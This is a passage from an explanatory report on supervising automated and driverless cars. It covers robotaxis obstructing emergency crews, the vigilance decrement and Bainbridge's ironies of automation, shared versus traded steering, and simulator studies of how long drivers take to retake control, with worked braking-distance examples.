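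A display only shows what the planner has decided, so if the planner hesitates at a four-way stop, an accurate light will flicker between "going" and "waiting". A sign telling one pedestrian to cross is also visible to a cyclist coming the other way, who may think it applies to them, and it doesn't indicate what traffic in the next lane will do. Brown raises the further difficulty that people who can see that a car is automated may be more patient with it or may take advantage of it.

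Neither approach helps the car interpret other people's behaviour. The family at the kerb might have stayed put if a panel had shown that the car was about to leave, but the car would still have missed their wave.

### Police, firefighters and a car with nobody to talk to

A safety operator at the wheel can see an officer's gesture, nod, and drive where the officer points, or open the window and ask. An employee in the passenger seat can at least talk to the officer. Remote staff may misread what the cameras show, as one did in a case involving a school bus.

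When a driverless car gets stuck with nobody aboard, emergency crews may have to deal with it. In March 2026, officials from San Francisco and Austin complained about Waymo's cars to federal regulators in a private meeting. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, based on a recording of the meeting, reports that crews were spending time during emergencies on frozen or stuck cars, and that one official described "backsliding" on earlier improvements. According to AI Directory, San Francisco's fire chief said that Waymo's cars frequently blocked fire station exits. Austin officials described a driverless car that held up an ambulance for about two minutes, and said that reaching Waymo's remote staff sometimes took longer than before.

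An Austin police leader also said that the cars often did not respond to officers' hand signals, despite what the company had told them. Waymo (2024) had listed "real-time response to first responder hand signals" among features it developed through closed-course tests and research with emergency officials. Both accounts may be accurate, since an officer on a test track probably stands in clear view and signals to one car, while an officer at a crash may be directing three lanes of traffic with a torch in one hand.

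Emergency crews have sometimes had to act as the human co-pilot and move driverless cars themselves. The Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026) cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents in which police or firefighters manually drove a Waymo, including at a mass shooting in Austin and a wildfire in California.

On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that these were rare edge cases and called for meetings by the end of the month to hear the companies' solutions. The letter was not a binding rule, and Holland & Knight (2026) point out that it named no company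 and set no performance standard. San Francisco was considering fines that month, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

Waymo declined to comment on the letter, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). It had responded to the spring complaints by saying it valued the crews' feedback and had trained more than 35,000 emergency responders. Training helps firefighters move a stuck car faster, but it also adds to their work.

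Drawing on a CNN investigation, Maxwell (2026) reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that Waymo has also argued that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. This is true, but an ambulance crew is more concerned with how often the cars get in the way at emergencies. Suppose that ten of the company's roughly 500,000 weekly rides, or 0.002%, obstruct an emergency crew. If only 1,000 of the 500,000 rides come across an emergency, the cars obstruct the crew in 1% of those encounters.

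### Reassuring the passengers

Passengers sometimes need another person as well. In January 2026, a man punched the windows of a Waymo in San Francisco and screamed at its passengers, Doug Fulop and two companions, for "giving money to a robot". San Francisco Download (2026) reports that Waymo's support staff told them to stay put. After six minutes the attacker stepped back, and the car detected a clear path and drove off. Fulop has not taken a Waymo at night since.

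A human driver might have found a way out sooner, or might have become the target. The passengers were on the line with someone who did not take control of the car. How reassuring that is probably depends on whether the person can do anything besides talk.

The need for a person aboard is usually more mundane. Maxwell reports that Waymo's staff have asked for welfare checks on passengers who did not get out, and that responders sometimes found drunk riders asleep in the back. A taxi driver would wake them. Waymo says it has cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half. An attendant with no driving licence could handle most of these cases, so a person aboard is useful partly for reasons other than driving skill.

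### Cars that accept help, or cars that need less of it

Some specialists in ergonomics, the study of how people work with machines, argue that designers should expect driverless cars to need help and should make that help easy to give. People already keep traffic moving when the usual rules don't apply, such as when the signals fail at a busy junction and drivers negotiate their way across with no officer present. A car that doesn't let people help loses that ability, and if it gets stuck, it soon blocks other cars.

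One proposal is that, for good cooperation, people must be able to observe what the car has detected, predict what it will do next, and direct it. A prototype in a driving simulator meets all three conditions. Its screen shows the vehicles the car has detected and its planned manoeuvre. If the person in the car expects someone to cut in, they look at that vehicle and press a button or say "watch out". The planner then gives more weight to slowing down or changing lanes. The person never has to take over, and the car keeps driving if they do nothing.

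Passengers and bystanders could help too. A passenger could clean a dirty sensor, or a remote worker could authorise a bystander to move a stranded car with a simple control. Volunteers might earn a basic certificate and small rewards. However, a stop button that anyone can reach will attract pranksters. It is also uncertain how willing people would be to help, and they may be more willing to free a street-cleaning robot that belongs to their town than a robot that belongs to a delivery company.

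The opposing view is that better models will learn these signals, as new drivers do. Cameras can capture hand signals, and a growing fleet records more of them every day. NHTSA's remark that emergency scenes are not edge cases supports this argument, because common events provide many training examples. If the models improve enough, equipping bystanders to rescue cars would be a lot of effort for a temporary problem.

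The officials' reports of backsliding suggest that a larger fleet and more data had not solved the problem by the spring of 2026. The software was not necessarily getting worse, because a larger fleet also meets more fire engines, so complaints can rise even if each car handles the average encounter better.

Even with better recognition, a driverless car would also need to acknowledge a traffic officer's instructions. An officer who waves a driver through looks for a nod or a movement of the wheels before turning to the next lane. If the car gives no such sign, the officer has to keep watching it. A light or spoken reply could help, provided the car gives it only when its planner has accepted the instruction.

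## Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

An alert person at the wheel could have corrected many of the failures described so far, such as driving between cones into a closed lane. But such failures are rare, and the person has to stay ready for them through hours of good driving. Psychologists studied this kind of work long before carmakers began to automate driving.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

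During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory.

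Mackworth's volunteers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps, and pressed a button whenever they saw it jump two steps at once. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double jumps per half hour, in sessions that usually lasted two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and they have found it in many other tasks.

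A telephone call or a half-hour break restored much of the loss, and so did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to concentrate had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may want more evidence before they press the button. The second change could be sensible, because volunteers tend to overestimate how common the signals are at first, then adjust. People may also stop looking for a while, which can look like a mixture of the first two changes in the data. The review concludes that no single explanation fits every case.

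A supervising driver may miss the car drifting towards the cones because they have stopped looking, or may see it but wait another second for more evidence.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating an industrial process can add to its human operator's problems. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

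The argument begins with a designer who considers people unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. By then something is usually wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. Experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level, while beginners overshoot in both directions. An expert who has spent months only watching may also overshoot, and may not be able to tell whether the fault or a clumsy correction is making the plant respond oddly.

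Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Some who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge argued that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This is less of a problem in a car, because the driver has an independent view of the road and can recognise a police officer's signal without knowing how the planner scored its options. Bainbridge's warning that automatic control can hide a growing fault by correcting for it applies more directly. A car with a soft tyre may feel normal while its lane-keeping system steers against the pull, until the system can no longer compensate.

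The paper's last irony is that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get little practice on the job. Bainbridge also saw little sense in training people to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point, arguing that engineers treat variation in human behaviour as a liability, although procedures and automation would rarely work without it.

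In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave designers a model for describing automation in four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do each stage to a greater or lesser degree. A blind-spot warning does much of the first two and leaves the others to the driver. A Level 2 system does much of all four, so the driver's main job is to check it. The researchers advised designers to consider how each choice would affect a person's workload, awareness, trust and skill, along with the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

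*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a laboratory experiment in which people performed best when the machine carried out the actions, but only while it worked normally. When it failed, people recovered less well if it had been carrying out the actions for them. This result supports Bainbridge, though the task was artificial. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the researcher David Kaber that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators of complex systems behave.

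### Four reasons for a missed intervention

Suppose a Level 2 car approaches cones that close its lane. A bored driver is daydreaming and doesn't see them. A driver who trusts the system too much sees them but expects the car to move over. A driver who has lost situation awareness looks up and decides to change lanes, not knowing a motorcycle is alongside. A driver who has lost skill understands the situation but brakes too late or swerves too hard. A warning chime may help the bored driver, but it won't show the driver changing lanes where the motorcycle is.

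The first problem may be fatigue rather than boredom. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) describes two theories of the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's attention as they monitor something over time. One holds that monitoring gives people too little to do, so their minds wander. The other holds that sustained attention is hard work and wears them out. Chong and Baldwin treat these as two kinds of fatigue. If a driver has the second kind, an extra task to relieve the monotony could make it worse.

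Drivers can overtrust automation even when they are not tired. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites an experiment in which drivers braked later in a takeover after using automation that had always worked than after using automation that worked half the time. Personal experience is also a poor guide to reliability. If a system fails 100 times per million miles, a driver still has a 37% chance of covering 10,000 miles without a failure. At 10 failures per million miles, the chance is 90%. A driver who covers that distance without a failure therefore cannot tell which of the two systems is in the car.

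Situation awareness means noticing what matters, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. De Winter and colleagues note that automation sometimes makes drivers more aware of the road if they have a reason to stay attentive, presumably because they no longer have to steer. But drivers can also lose track of what the car is doing, for example by assuming that lane steering is on when it has switched off.

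There is less evidence on loss of skill. In a 1958 experiment, people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointed straight ahead, then stopped practising for up to two years. Those who had stopped for one or two years were worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. A recovery that quick would help someone going back to ordinary driving, but not a driver with five seconds to act. The volunteers had practised for eight hours at most, whereas most drivers have practised for years and still drive by hand on some trips, so loss of skill is probably a bigger danger for people who learn to drive in highly automated cars. Bainbridge anticipated this effect in industrial plants, where the first supervisors had been manual operators but later ones would not have been.

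### How a better machine can make a worse team

If a person is the only safeguard, the number of failures that nobody corrects is:

Unrecovered failures = machine failures × share the person misses

Suppose a car's system makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and the driver misses 5% of them, leaving five uncorrected. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable, but the driver relaxes and misses 60% of the 10 remaining errors, leaving six uncorrected. The car and driver together are now slightly less safe than before. The break-even miss rate is 50%, or 5 of the 10 errors. All of these figures, including those in the table, are invented.

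| Failures per million miles | Share missed | Unrecovered failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 |
| 4 | 100% | 4 |

The team gets worse only if the share of failures the driver misses grows by a larger factor than the number of failures shrinks. In the example, that share grows twelvefold while failures fall tenfold. The last row shows that once the system fails fewer than five times per million miles, the result is better than the original even if the driver sleeps through every failure. The danger lies between the original system and that point, where the machine is reliable enough that people stop watching but still needs supervision.

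The miss rate can rise without drivers becoming less attentive. Suppose that 90 of the original 100 errors are slow drifts, of which the driver misses one, and 10 are sudden swerves, of which the driver misses four. If engineers eliminate the drifts, only the harder cases remain, so the miss rate rises from 5% to 40% even though the number of unrecovered errors falls from five to four. For that number to reach six, the driver would also have to miss two swerves that they would previously have caught. The car and driver together therefore do worse only if the driver's behaviour changes or the car begins to fail in new ways that are harder to catch.

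Such a change is plausible, because people in laboratory experiments detect rarer signals less accurately. But Mackworth's volunteers saw about 24 signals an hour. At an average of 40 miles per hour, a car that fails 10 times per million miles fails once in 2,500 hours, which is 60,000 times as rare. The experiments cannot show the miss rate for failures this rare. It might keep rising, or it might level off because people look at the road out of habit or fear. A camera that monitors the driver could also hold it down.

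The formula also counts a scraped wheel and a fatal crash equally, and it leaves out cases where the driver takes over when the car is right. It gives a rate per mile, so if easier driving leads people to travel much further, the number of crashes can rise while the rate falls.

### Keeping the person attentive

The most direct response is to reduce the share of events that people miss. Mackworth's results suggest that short shifts, breaks and feedback work better than reminders to be careful. *The vigilance decrement* describes a later experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the loss of vigilance. A company can schedule breaks for its safety operators, but nobody schedules them for private car owners.

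Rewards may also help. Chong and Baldwin report that drivers who earned points for steady steering and avoiding hazards took longer to tire and were less prone to accidents. However, they were driving by hand, and a supervising driver may go an hour without doing anything measurable to reward.

If the car failed more often, people would stay alert, but Bainbridge warned that they would stop trusting it. It is better to have frequent failures in training. The National Academies describe several studies in which people who first practised with frequent signals later did better even when signals were rare. Bainbridge also suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical.

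People can pass a check on their attention without being attentive. Bainbridge noted that operators who had to keep a written log could copy down numbers without taking them in. A car that only checks for a hand on the wheel has much the same weakness, since a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road.

### Sharing the controls

Most partly automated cars use traded control, in which either the system or the person steers at any given time. With shared control, both steer at once. In the version that de Winter and colleagues discuss, a motor applies a gentle force to the steering wheel. The driver feels which way the system is steering and can follow it or push against it without switching it off.

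Their article is written as a debate. David Abbink argues that drivers who keep their hands on the wheel stay aware of the road and notice when the system reaches its limits. In a simulator study he cites, the sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over control ran off the road. Joost de Winter replies that a total failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that shared control also has problems. In one simulator study, drivers averaged 113 km/h with shared steering and 106 km/h without it, and the extra speed took away some of the safety they might have gained.

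De Winter also uses an experiment with emergency steering to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies. If the system steers correctly in 99% of them and into danger in the rest, he expects 10 collisions when it steers alone, 55 when it shares control with strong guidance, and 228 when it shares control with weak guidance. Sharing leads to more collisions because a slow or mistaken driver can spoil a correct manoeuvre. This is a strong argument for letting the car handle split-second emergencies that it has detected. But Abbink had already excluded emergency systems from the dispute, the 99% is an assumption, and the calculation doesn't cover hazards the car never detects. The article ends in partial agreement that trading control works better in simple surroundings and sharing it works better in moderately complex ones.

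In *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2019), Lex Fridman, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes partnership with the human driver the main engineering goal. He rejects the common view that people drive badly and work poorly with automation. He advises engineers to "solve the human-robot interaction problem perfectly" and accept imperfect perception and control. His prototype estimates the driver's gaze, mental load and activity 30 times a second. It shows the driver what its software has detected and how uncertain it is, and a second network checks the main system.

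Fridman considers hiding a system's flaws a serious mistake, since they are what the driver most needs to know about. Decades earlier, Bainbridge objected to solutions of this kind because an operator will not watch a display if the computer hardly ever fails. Fridman could answer that the car also monitors the driver, but his paper describes a prototype and doesn't show that such cars crash less.

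In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2015), Shlomo Zilberstein, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, starts from the possibility that the person won't respond. The paper defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate alone under some conditions but may need a person to reach its goal. The person and the system take turns in control rather than sharing it continuously. A "strong" system includes the person in its plans and always stays in a safe state, even if that person is slow or makes a mistake.

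Before a difficult junction, a strong system would slow down early enough to stop if the driver didn't take over, whereas a weak one would keep going and rely on the driver to react in time. The safety guarantee depends on a realistic model of human behaviour and on the system correctly identifying its own state. If a car has mislabelled a cyclist as a bollard, it may wrongly calculate that it is safe.

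### Taking the person out of the driving task

Google, whose driverless car project became Waymo, decided against relying on a driver after a trial in late 2012. It let employees use automated cars for the motorway part of their commute and told them to pay attention the whole time. Video from the cars showed one employee turning round to search the back seat for a phone charger. In a 2015 report, Google wrote that making a car drive itself was hard, but that it was probably "just as hard to get people to pay attention" when they were bored or tired.

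In Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, which quotes the report, the engineer Hod Lipson and the writer Melba Kurman argue that when two parties share responsibility for a critical task, each may assume that the other will act. They conclude that carmakers should skip the stages in which people and software take turns driving.

Poor supervision alone does not justify removing the driver. In the invented example, a driver who misses 60% of failures still catches four out of ten, so removing the driver raises unrecovered failures from six to ten. The argument for removal works only if the machine improves enough to make up for that loss, or if it can turn most of its failures into harmless stops. Lipson and Kurman are more convincing about where to put the effort, because a company that cannot count on a driver has to build a car that can operate safely without one.

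The company still has to get through the dangerous middle range of reliability. During testing, its safety operators supervise a car in which they are less and less likely to have to intervene. After testing, people outside the car take on some of the tasks that the designers could not automate. Firefighters, for example, have had to move stuck robotaxis.

### What airline co-pilots have that drivers lack

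Airliners fly on autopilot for much of a trip, and pilots supervise them with a very good safety record. Abbink argues that this success may not carry over to cars, because airlines select and train their pilots, put them in pairs, and support them with checklists and air traffic control. Pilots also usually have more time to react than drivers do.

Training does not remove the problem even in aviation. In 2017, the American aviation regulator asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed. A simulator study found that short-haul pilots, who land more often, had better manual skills than long-haul pilots. But the two groups flew different aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

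A second professional helps most if the two people do not make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of failures, independently of the other. Together they would miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 50%, together they would miss 25%, which is worse than one careful person alone. Airlines limit this risk by having one pilot fly and the other monitor. Two employees in a test car would need a similar division of work.

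In 2009, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice affected the plane's speed sensors. The plane had more than one trained pilot, and the crew had a little over four minutes to respond, which is longer than any driver gets. They misjudged the situation, and all 228 people aboard died. Lipson and Kurman use the crash as a warning about sudden handovers. It shows that the airline safeguards can fail, but not how often they work, since flights on which the crew calmly takes over rarely make the news.

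A robotaxi company could provide the same training and a second professional, but it cannot give them the same amount of time to react. At 110 km/h, a driver who first notices the cones 150 metres ahead reaches them in about five seconds.

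## Experiments on watching the road and taking back control

Whether five seconds is enough to take back control depends on what the driver is doing at the start. A driver already watching the road may need only one second to react, but one reading a message has to look up, work out what the cones mean, choose what to do, and get their hands and feet back to the controls. Researchers have timed these responses in well over a hundred experiments, mostly in driving simulators.

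### How a takeover experiment works

A volunteer sits in the simulator and lets the car drive, and might watch a video, talk on the phone or do a memory exercise in the meantime. After some minutes, an alarm warns of something ahead that the automated system can't handle. The volunteer has to start driving before the car reaches it. In six of these experiments, it was two crashed cars blocking the lane.

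*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes how a driver responds to a takeover request. The driver notices the alarm, makes sense of the scene, decides what to do, moves their hands and feet into position, and steers or brakes. Researchers can time several of these steps separately, but most report the takeover time, from the request until manual driving begins.

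Experiments differ in how they measure takeover time. Some measure until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, measures until the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. This definition is more useful because people get their hands back to the wheel about equally fast in easy and hard situations, so the time they take to do so reveals little about whether they have understood the situation.

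The other important quantity is the time budget, which is how long the car would take to reach the obstacle if it kept its current lane and speed.

Researchers also measure how well people take over, for example by how hard they brake, how close they come to the obstacle and how much they swerve. Liang and colleagues found 38 such indicators in use and no agreed standard. Researchers in one study treated a large minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover. Those in another objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

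### The average driver and the slow one

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Their mean is 2.72 seconds, a figure later researchers often quote, but the averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Two of the studies show why the range is so wide. In one, volunteers had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the other, the request to take back control started a 60-second countdown, and those volunteers took 19.8 seconds because they had more time.

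Takeover time also rises with the time budget when budgets are shorter. An earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Takeover time therefore partly reflects how urgent drivers think the situation is. A short takeover time also doesn't prove that the takeover was good, since drivers with very little time tend to overreact.

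The average takeover time also hides the slow drivers. Most people respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12% higher than the median. Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, point out in their 2020 lecture *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

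Takeovers in real cars look faster. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds overall. But the drivers were probably employees already watching the road in test cars, so they could respond sooner than a volunteer watching a film.

### How far the car travels in the meantime

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car covers 30 × 2.72 ≈ 82 metres before the average driver does anything. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, a firm stop on a dry road, then takes:

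Braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 m

The car needs about 157 metres in all. Researchers often use a time budget of seven seconds, which at this speed puts the obstacle 210 metres ahead. The table shows what happens when drivers react faster or slower, assuming the car keeps its speed until they brake and they don't steer round the obstacle.

| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Total distance needed to stop | Result with an obstacle 210 m ahead |
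|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | 34 m | 109 m | Stops 101 m short |
| 2.72 s | 82 m | 157 m | Stops 53 m short |
| 4.5 s | 135 m | 210 m | Stops just as it reaches the obstacle |
| 5 s | 150 m | 225 m | Hits it at 48 km/h |
| 6 s | 180 m | 255 m | Hits it at 84 km/h |

The driver in the last row took back control a full second before the time budget ran out, but would have needed a budget of at least 8.5 seconds to stop in time.

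Such drivers may not be very unusual. In one simulator experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers with no side task averaged 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If their times followed a bell curve, or a moderately skewed one, 18 to 20% would have taken longer than 4.5 seconds. Many could still have avoided a crash by steering, though that is harder in heavy traffic.

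### Why not always give more time?

Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into two parts:

Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to look round, manoeuvre and make up for a slow start. Researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and Mercedes-Benz allowed its drivers 10. In the experiments behind these recommendations, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the 75 metres of braking use up 2.5 seconds of that buffer.

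The warning time a driver needs before taking back control also depends on speed. In one study, seven seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. A slower car needs less of that time for braking.

A time budget can be too long because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then get worse. They expect the decline mainly because drivers find long handovers inefficient and uncomfortable. The case against a long budget is still weaker than the case against a short one, because they expect safety to stay high and older volunteers in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

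The review recommends adaptive time budgets. The car would estimate how long the driver needs, from signs such as where they are looking and whether their hands are free, and add a suitable buffer. But at 30 metres per second, it can offer fifteen seconds only if it identifies the problem 450 metres in advance. Its map could include a planned lane closure, but not a box that has just fallen off a lorry.

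### Traffic, phones and sleep

In all three of Zhang and colleagues' analyses, people took longer to take back control when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, when the situation was less urgent, and when they had not yet been through a takeover in the experiment. They also took longer when the request to take over was only visual or when there was no request. Age had no consistent effect.

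A phone conversation seems to delay drivers less than heavy traffic does. In the heavy-traffic experiment, going from light to heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds to the young drivers' average time to take back control. Talking on the phone added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, depending on the traffic.

Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, found something similar with a different measure. In a simulator, 38 drivers faced either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, or a crashed car in the lane. Beforehand, the drivers held a conversation, did a memory task or did nothing extra. The researchers timed the manoeuvre from the driver's first input until the car had passed the hazard or stopped. With no extra task, the manoeuvre took about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 6.5 seconds less for the crashed car. Neither the conversation nor the memory task made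 a detectable difference to the time.

Distraction may still be harmful. The measure leaves out the delay before the driver's first input, where distraction would probably show most, and the estimate is wide enough that conversation could have shortened the manoeuvre by 2.8 seconds or lengthened it by 2 seconds. Drivers may also take longer because they are being careful. The experiment does suggest that a car's system for predicting how a takeover will go should account for the hazard as well as the driver.

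The drivers braked more gently than assumed in the table. When braking for the pedestrian, they decelerated at an average of 3.3 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would need nearly 140 metres to stop instead of 75.

Sleep is a much bigger problem. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, asked 24 people to sleep no more than four hours the night before and then nap in a simulator seat reclined to 45 degrees. After 20, 40 or 60 minutes, the seat moved upright and an alarm sounded, and they had 30 seconds to take over. They took 16.4 seconds on average (standard deviation 6.4 seconds), in which time a car at 30 metres per second would travel 492 metres.

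This figure is not directly comparable with 2.72 seconds because it measures how long people took to press a button on an empty road, with a long time limit that may have encouraged them not to hurry. It also appears to include drives in which they were already awake. After waking from all but the lightest sleep, people's hearts beat about 9.5 times a minute faster than when they had already been awake, but their brains showed more of the slow waves typical of sleep and they made more driving errors. A monitoring system that relied on heart rate could mistake such a driver for an alert one.

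Aviation guidelines advise pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer returned less than a minute after waking, and the incident that followed injured seven passengers.

### When the warning comes too late

All these budgets depend on the car requesting a takeover in good time, but a Level 2 car may not issue a request at all. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two Level 2 models on a closed track in Chengdu. On a bend with a radius of 250 metres, both stayed in their lane at 60 km/h. One drifted out at 90 km/h, and both did at 120 km/h.

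Neither car issued a takeover request. The nearest equivalent was a lane-departure warning, which sounded between 0.42 and 0.79 seconds before the car left its lane. Three of the four warnings the researchers list gave the driver less time than the shortest average in the meta-analysis. The lane-keeping function also switched off as soon as the warning sounded, when the driver needed its help.

On a straight road at 60 km/h, neither car recognised or warned of an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. Both detected a pedestrian standing along the road and sounded a warning, but did not slow down.

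Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over braking and 1.87 seconds to take over steering. Both figures are poorly supported. The first is the sum of the 2.72-second average from the meta-analysis and 1.40 seconds, the average time left before impact when the test drivers stepped in. But many drivers are slower than average, and the test drivers had instructions to wait until two seconds before impact if the car did nothing. The second adds the same 1.40 seconds to the 0.47 seconds of warning that one of the cars gave, which doesn't measure how long a driver needs. The two drivers were also young, experienced and fully briefed, so the test is much better evidence about the cars than about drivers.

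### Spotting the hazard without help

If no warning comes, the driver has to notice the hazard alone. Eric Greenlee, a psychologist at Texas Tech University, led a study in which volunteers watched the road from a simulated automated car. He told Inside Science's *Caution* (2018) that they detected about 80% of hazards at the beginning of the drive and only 50% by the end. Their reactions also slowed. The share of hazards they missed rose from about 20% to 50%, which would cancel out the benefit of making the car two and a half times as reliable.

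The wider evidence is mostly consistent with this. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 studies of vigilance in partly automated driving. In one study, when a parked van suddenly pulled out, people supervising an automated car responded more slowly than people driving by hand. In another, 22 people drove for an hour on a real motorway and pressed a button whenever they felt a vibration. They responded more slowly with automation than without it, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive.

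Some results were weaker. Responses did not slow significantly when the task was to spot red cars or a particular billboard. A study of 30 drivers found no significant difference between manual and automated driving, but each drive had only two critical events, too few to detect a modest effect.

Adding more events creates another problem, because frequent events keep people alert. One of the 20 studies staged 15 critical events in 40 minutes, or one every 2 minutes and 40 seconds. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of a partly automated car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to four hours at 65 miles per hour. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much vigilance drops on real roads.

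### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it

The obvious remedy is to make sure drivers keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Trent Victor and colleagues tested this remedy with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car as it followed another vehicle. After the automated car had driven well for 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automated car did not avoid the object in its path.

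Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Some drivers were also told explicitly about the system's limits and their own responsibility, but this did not prevent the crashes either.

The researchers think the drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act. After the car had driven for half an hour without a mistake, they could reasonably expect it to brake or steer, and by the time it clearly wouldn't, it was too late. A camera watching such a driver would detect nothing wrong. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build cars that don't rely on the driver or make the need to act unmistakable.

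*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a later simulator experiment that also separated looking from acting. It found little sign that automation delayed people's first look at a hazard. But people supervising a Level 2 system began to respond later than those driving by hand, with less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard became urgent.

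Keeping hands on the wheel still has some value, because moving them there takes time. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a simulator study in which a Level 2 system reached its steering limit in a bend. The drivers took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to respond by steering, partly because they first had to take hold of the wheel. All 32 ended up in the oncoming lane. A driver already holding the wheel would have saved some of that time, which supports Abbink's argument for shared steering, at least when the automated steering fails without warning.

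In a second test, the car braked for no reason. Drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so. Sixteen of the drivers had read about the system in the format of a real car manual, and at least nine of them must have been among those who failed.

### What better warnings gain

The type of alarm affects how quickly people take back control. Liang and colleagues list the results of an experiment that tested seven combinations of sound, vibration and visual signals. People watching a video took over in an average of 2.42 seconds with a visual signal alone and 1.88 seconds when the seat or another surface also vibrated. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 16 metres in the 0.54 seconds saved. For people on the phone, adding vibration saved 0.41 seconds. Takeovers were slightly slower when sound was added to the other two signals.

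These gains are smaller than the differences between drivers, whose times had a standard deviation of about one second. Sounding the same alarm one second earlier would give every driver another 30 metres.

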